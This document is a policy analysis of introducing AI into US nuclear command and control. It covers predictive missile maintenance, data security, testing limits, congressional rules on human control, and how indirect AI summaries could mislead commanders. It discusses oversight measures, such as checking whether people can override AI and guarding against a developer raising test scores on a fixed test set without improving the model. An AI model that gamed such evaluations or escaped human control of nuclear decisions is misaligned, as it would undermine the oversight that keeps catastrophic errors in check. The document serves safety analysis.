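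If technicians replace a part because a model predicts it will fail, nobody will see whether it would have failed, which makes the model's forecasts harder to check. The Department of War's summary of the inspector general's audit includes a recommendation for a standard way to mark parts removed because of a forecast. Technicians could then test some of those parts on a bench. If most still worked perfectly, the model would be leading to too many replacements.

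Aging equipment can also become unusable without breaking down. Stassis (2026), in *Contamination prompts Wyoming air base to halt Minuteman III communications testers*, reports traces of PCBs, which are toxic chemicals, on kits that technicians at F.E. Warren Air Force Base used to test the missiles' communications. A contaminated kit can still work normally, so a model trained on breakdowns would have no basis for flagging it. A search of old design documents for parts that contain PCBs might identify it.

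### Whether maintenance is a low-risk use

Maintenance looks like the safest of the five proposed uses of AI because software that forecasts the failure of a power supply has no part in judging an attack or sending an order. A technician can usually inspect the part before replacing it, and many bad forecasts will do no harm beyond wasting a day. Developers can also compare forecasts with real failures every month, which they cannot do for a tool meant to recognize a nuclear attack.

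The risk grows if managers use forecasts to cancel scheduled inspections. In the power supply example, two of the 60 unflagged units will fail, and staff who assumed that unflagged units were healthy would stop looking for them. A flaw in the model could be worse, because it might lead staff to neglect the same part in every silo. Keeping the old inspection schedule until the model has a good record would limit this danger but delay most of the savings.

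Extra maintenance has risks too. In 2014, a Minuteman III at F.E. Warren stopped working during a diagnostic test, and a crew looking for the cause had an accident that injured no one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Mishap Withheld*, investigators found that the team chief had been properly trained but took a step not in the technical instructions. The accident did not involve AI, but crews will have more chances to make such mistakes if a model's predictions lead to more silo visits.

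Combining the data creates a security risk. An intruder who broke into one of the 60 current systems might learn the repair history of one component, but one who broke into the combined system might learn which silos were out of service, which spares had run out and which faults the Air Force could not fix. Together, the records might reveal something that ought to be secret, even if each one is unclassified.

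The Air Force recently had a breach in Cloud One, a shared system. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) describes it as a service that combines applications for logistics, command and control, personnel data and other purposes. The breach may not have exposed missile data, but putting many applications in one place gives an intruder more to find. The 60 scattered systems are not necessarily safer, since some old hard drives may be poorly protected and unmonitored. The Air Force will have to decide who may see the combined data before it lets the agent operate.

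Maintenance data can also affect decisions outside the repair shop. An agent that could change records might mark a broken missile as ready, and that error could reach the force status reports that STRATCOM uses to prepare options for a president. Limiting the agent to reading records and having it link every answer to its source would remove much of this risk, because engineers could check its answers against the original documents. With those limits, maintenance seems a less risky use of AI than missile warning or automatic network defense.

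### The evidence grades

| Use | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting failures on military aircraft | Use in some Air Force programs and the Army commander's account | Fielded |
| Analyzing the ICBM supply chain | The $31 million contract, though the role of AI in it is unclear | Funded or solicited |
| AI agent for Minuteman III data | The July 2026 request for information | Suggested |
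| Forecasting failures in NC3 equipment generally | Rose's proposal | Suggested |

The Minuteman III agent would move up to "funded or solicited" if the Air Force invited bids to build it or budgeted money for it. For NC3 equipment generally, a first step would be an official statement that the planned classified maintenance system will include failure forecasts. The lack of company announcements is some evidence that AI forecasting is not yet common in NC3, at least for equipment with unclassified maintenance records.

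## What must be settled before an AI tool is admitted

Even maintenance software, probably the least risky of the five uses, needs access to military data and permission to run on a military network. If a tool will inform nuclear decisions, someone also has to test it, define what people will do with its output, and check it again whenever its developer changes it. STRATCOM has complained mostly about data, staff and permission, while outside experts worry more about testing, how people will use the output, and rechecking after changes.

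### Usable data and people who understand it

Incompatible data formats, which Cotton named as an obstacle in October 2024, are easier to fix than differences in meaning, because a program can convert one format into another. Differences in meaning are also harder to find. For example, a missile wing might call a weapon "available" if a crew could launch it now, while a bomber wing might use the word for an aircraft that could take off in six hours. Software that added the two figures would produce a misleading total, and no one could detect the mistake from the files alone.

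In the same speech, Cotton urged the offices that own data to treat it as "communal assets" for the whole government. He warned that leaders might otherwise receive contradictory or disjointed information. He also endorsed the seven goals of the Pentagon's 2020 data strategy, which include making data accessible, linked and secure. Those goals can conflict, because linking data gives an intruder more to find in one place, as with the Minuteman maintenance records.

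Planning tools also need data that someone has checked against reality. Participants made this point at a February 2025 workshop of 30 people from government, universities and policy groups, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They also thought much of NC3 was too old to run AI in operations soon, which left time to decide where AI belonged before the new equipment arrived.

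STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement also listed a need for data scientists who can work at several levels of classification. Cotton had acknowledged in his speech that the military cannot match industry salaries, though he hoped the work itself would persuade people to stay. If STRATCOM has too few of these data scientists, it will have to rely on a tool's developer to judge whether the tool works.

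### Permission to run

Cotton also complained about how long it takes to get an "authority to operate", a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a particular system on a military network. The developer documents how the system works and what protects it, assessors check those protections, and the official weighs the remaining weaknesses against the need for the system. Cotton did not say how long this process took.

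Some of the delay may be unnecessary, such as time spent repeating the same checks for a second network. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal. Accepting another office's completed assessment would fit that instruction. Skipping an assessment would save more time but could let an intruder into NC3 networks.

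Security approval also leaves a large question open. It establishes that a system is acceptably protected, but a well-protected program can still miscount missiles.

### Testing for an attack that has never happened

There is no data from a large nuclear attack, so testers have to use substitutes such as past launches, simulations and exercises. They can also run a new tool alongside the existing method for a year without showing crews its output, then compare the results. This would reveal how the tool behaves on ordinary days without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

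None of these substitutes reproduces the whole system under attack. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that no current model or simulation can capture the entire nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. The difficulty is the number of possible interactions. As a rough count, testing 250 systems one at a time takes 250 tests, but those systems form 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 pairs. Most pairs never exchange data, but an error can also pass through three or four systems in turn, and testers could not try every such chain.

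People are difficult to test too. Exercise participants know that no missiles are coming, so they may question a tool more calmly than they would in a real attack, or accept its answer because a mistake would have no serious consequences.

These tests can show that a tool is unfit, but not that it would work in a nuclear war. Shanahan describes the standard of accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations as absolute. A machine-learning model always has some chance of error, so no test could show that it meets that standard. Examiners can be stricter about the design around the model. For example, they can verify that a program that classifies radar tracks can label a report but not delete it.

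Testing also needs staff and money. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for testing autonomous weapons and military AI under realistic conditions, against adversaries that adapt. In the same year, the administration asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

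### What Congress has required

Congress addressed AI in nuclear forces in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, which it passed in December 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the policy statement, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It covers three things:

- The functioning of weapon systems.
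- The validation of communications from command authorities, which includes a crew's check that an order is genuine.
- The principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". A person has to do something, such as turn a key, so an order cannot take effect merely because nobody objected.

According to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025), the section also mentions opportunities to strengthen strategic communications and advises particular care in reducing the risks.

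Section 1638 has modest legal force. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as a "Sense of Congress", the usual term for a nonbinding opinion. The text goes somewhat further by declaring a policy of the United States. Officials and courts can use such a declaration to interpret other laws, and senators can ask a commander whether a project is consistent with it. But the policy statement uses "should not" instead of the "may not" of a prohibition, names no one to check compliance, and sets no penalty.

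Two months after Congress passed the FY2025 NDAA, the workshop participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for deciding where AI could enter NC3. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the relevant section of the act, therefore goes too far in claiming that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making.

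Two measures in the fiscal 2026 act could help, though they cover the Pentagon's use of AI generally and set no specific rule for NC3. One created a steering committee on future AI, whose work includes assessing whether people can override AI through technical, policy or operational controls, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The other is a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's main provisions.

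The fiscal 2027 bill could go further. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include it. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

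The ban on AI launch decisions has some chance of surviving. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had introduced similar limits, said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that inclusion in the bill's base text meant both parties agreed. But *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that only the House had passed its version by mid-October. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

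These rules differ most in how they treat the information that reaches a president:

| Rule | Status | Launch decided by a machine | AI that informs the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | Contrary to policy | Not directly addressed |
| Cotton's "in the loop" pledge | Official policy, repeated from the 2022 review | Ruled out | Requires a human, but does not define the role |
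| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill | Not law | Prohibited | No specific ban, even for targeting |

Cotton's pledge is the broadest because it covers actions critical to "informing" the president as well as carrying out orders. It is also the easiest to change, since an administration can revise its policy without a vote. Shanahan notes that the State Department's draft declaration on military AI included a similar commitment to human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

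### What "in the loop" leaves open

The human-in-the-loop rule excludes a launch by machine, as Lieutenant General Gebara has stressed, but it leaves open how much of what a president sees has been selected by software.

Suppose 10,000 intelligence reports arrive on the first day of a crisis. Software picks 20 for a staff officer, who approves them and condenses them into a one-page briefing. The officer can check those 20 for errors, but not all of the 9,980 that the software left out. If one of those was vital, reading a random 100 of them would give the officer about a 1 percent chance of finding it. The president would probably never learn of that report, even though a human approved everything in the briefing.

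If analysts all use the same program to sort their reports, they may all miss the same thing. Presidents have always depended on staff to select information for them, and staff leave things out too. But a dozen analysts sorting reports themselves are likely to have different blind spots, and a president can ask them what they left out and why.

Hays argues that nominal human oversight often fails under time pressure, complexity or mental overload. He wants designers to build the human role into the display, for instance by showing the tradeoffs between several scenarios instead of asking for a yes or no. That would give civilian leaders room to consider diplomacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns of a gradual shift from a person "in the loop", who makes the decision, to a person "on the loop", who only watches the software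 make it. The two might use identical screens, but testers could tell them apart by feeding the software bad data and counting how often the person rejected the result.

A workable rule for a particular tool would specify who is responsible, what that person must see, how long they have to respond, and what happens if they do nothing. If a warning program sends its assessment unless an officer objects within 30 seconds, a distracted officer has in effect approved it. If the program waits for approval, the same distraction causes a delay. Both designs have a human in the loop, and which one is safer depends on whether a missed warning or a false one would do more harm at that point in the system.

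### AI outside the nuclear system

Shanahan's main worry is that AI can influence nuclear decisions without being part of NC3. Intelligence agencies, conventional forces and ordinary planning staffs produce information that may reach nuclear commanders. Even if STRATCOM controlled every AI tool in its own system, those commanders might not know that AI had shaped what they were told.

An intelligence agency might use a language model to summarize an intercepted message about missile launchers. The message says the launchers *will* leave their base for an exercise next week, but the summary says they *have* left. A second AI tool, which plans satellite coverage for conventional forces, uses the summary and reports a "possible dispersal". STRATCOM's staff now have two reports that seem to support each other, although both come from the same error in verb tense. This could happen even if a person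 approved each report and NC3 itself contained no AI.

In 2024, almost a year before Shanahan's article, Cotton called for research into the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decisions and into cascading effects, in which one model's error spreads to others. Indirect integration may matter sooner than direct use because, as Scharre and Depp observe, the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning and intelligence analysis.

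Shanahan also writes that there is no evidence any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's 2025 statement about adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". The workshop participants also believed that simple forms of AI were already used in early warning and signal processing. Shanahan's argument about indirect influence doesn't depend on his claim, though.

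As a minimum remedy, he wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, including language models, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would help only if the label was specific enough for a planner to know what to check, such as "AI translation, original not checked," and stayed attached when another office quoted the report. A label reading "AI used" will be almost useless to a planner once most reports involve AI somewhere.

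Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* explains that this includes documenting a tool's limitations and the origin of its data. STRATCOM could ask for those records before relying on a report. But the records describe a tool's general performance, so they might not show that it had misread a particular message.

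### The risks of leaving AI out

Keeping AI out of NC3 would not close this indirect path, and human mistakes would remain. Hays cites the cruiser USS Vincennes' 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people, as a warning about rushed decisions. But the Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. Better use of the computers' data might have prevented the attack.

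Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, help verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. He expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more national security tasks, and calls humans "highly fallible". He also warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of a leader during a crisis. A staff without AI tools might take longer to recognize the forgery.

The argument against excluding AI tools is strongest where the current method is known to be poor and people can check the tool's output. Even then, a tool that beats the current method may not be justified, because something simpler might work better. The workshop participants recommended comparing each proposal with changes in doctrine, reorganization and ordinary technical upgrades. For example, if the aim is to give a president more time, a fair comparison would include a policy of not launching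 ICBMs on warning.

### Two ways to judge a tool

Hays and the Federation's framework proposal offer different ways to decide how much caution a tool needs. The Federation published both, but they start from different questions. Hays ranks uses by the harm that could follow:

- Low risk includes predictive maintenance, monitoring the condition of equipment, and training simulators.
- Medium risk includes assisting with targeting, rerouting messages, and sorting information in command centers.
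- High risk includes launching without human authorization, assessing threats with models nobody can inspect or verify, and giving advice in a fast-moving crisis that people treat as authoritative.

Under the framework proposal, the government would instead test each tool for three weaknesses. The first is confabulation, in which a model presents false information as fact. The second is poor interaction between the tool and its users, including automation bias, which testers would measure in operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The third is vulnerability to attack. STRATCOM and four other defense and nuclear organizations would write the framework, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it.

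In Hays's ranking, a language model that sorts and summarizes intelligence reports in STRATCOM's command center would be a medium-risk use on a quiet day. In a fast-moving crisis, the same software could become high-risk if officers treated its summaries as authoritative. STRATCOM would therefore have to plan for the worst situation in which anyone might use it, or switch it off when a crisis began.

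Under the framework, testers might find that one summary in 1,000 contains an invented fact, and that tired officers catch 80 percent of these errors. One summary in 5,000 would mislead its reader, or one every 25 days at 200 summaries a day. The proposal does not set a pass mark, so this result would not settle whether to admit the tool.

If a developer made the model 10 times more accurate, its test results would improve greatly, and an official relying on them might approve it for use in a crisis. But Hays's ranking would not change, because the possible harm would be the same. The ranking also gives no way to choose between an accurate summarizer and an inaccurate one. One sensible way to combine the two methods would be to use the ranking to set the pass mark for the tests, so that the same model had to meet a much stricter standard for use in a crisis than in a training exercise.

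A test for confabulation counts false statements, so a summary that left out the most important report could still get a perfect score. Hays recognizes that sorting information can bias leaders' decisions, but he does not propose a way to measure that bias. If an intelligence agency ran the same model, probably neither method would cover it, because Hays ranks procedures within NC3 and the proposed framework covers only NC3 and the warhead stockpile.

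### Review after changes

Approval applies only to the version that was tested, but developers change AI models often. A new version can be better on average and still fail where the old one worked. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly and its replacement gets 960. The new version may have fixed 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. If those 30 all involve missiles launched from submarines, the update is dangerous. Crews who had learned when to distrust the old version would also have to learn when to distrust the new one.

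Reviewers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and hide some cases from the developer. A developer who sees the same 1,000 cases before every update can raise the score without improving the model.

Refusing all updates would avoid new errors but preserve old ones, including security flaws that attackers may have discovered. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent security repairs quickly and hold other changes until testing is complete, with the previous version ready to restore. The model's behavior can also change without an update. Connecting it to a new sensor, giving it different instructions or letting another office use it could each produce errors that the original tests did not cover.

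Hays suggests letting qualified, cleared users flag and correct a tool's output, with a record of every version. He prefers this to occasional updates that users cannot inspect. The record would help investigators reconstruct why a tool gave a particular answer. But a mistaken or disloyal user could introduce errors, so corrections would need testing before they changed the model for everyone.

A review has little value if commanders cannot act on a bad result. The workshop participants worried that people who relied on AI would lose their skills and panic if it failed. According to Liang, the Senate committee's bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. STRATCOM could test those skills by switching a tool off without warning during an exercise and timing how long its staff took to do the work by hand.
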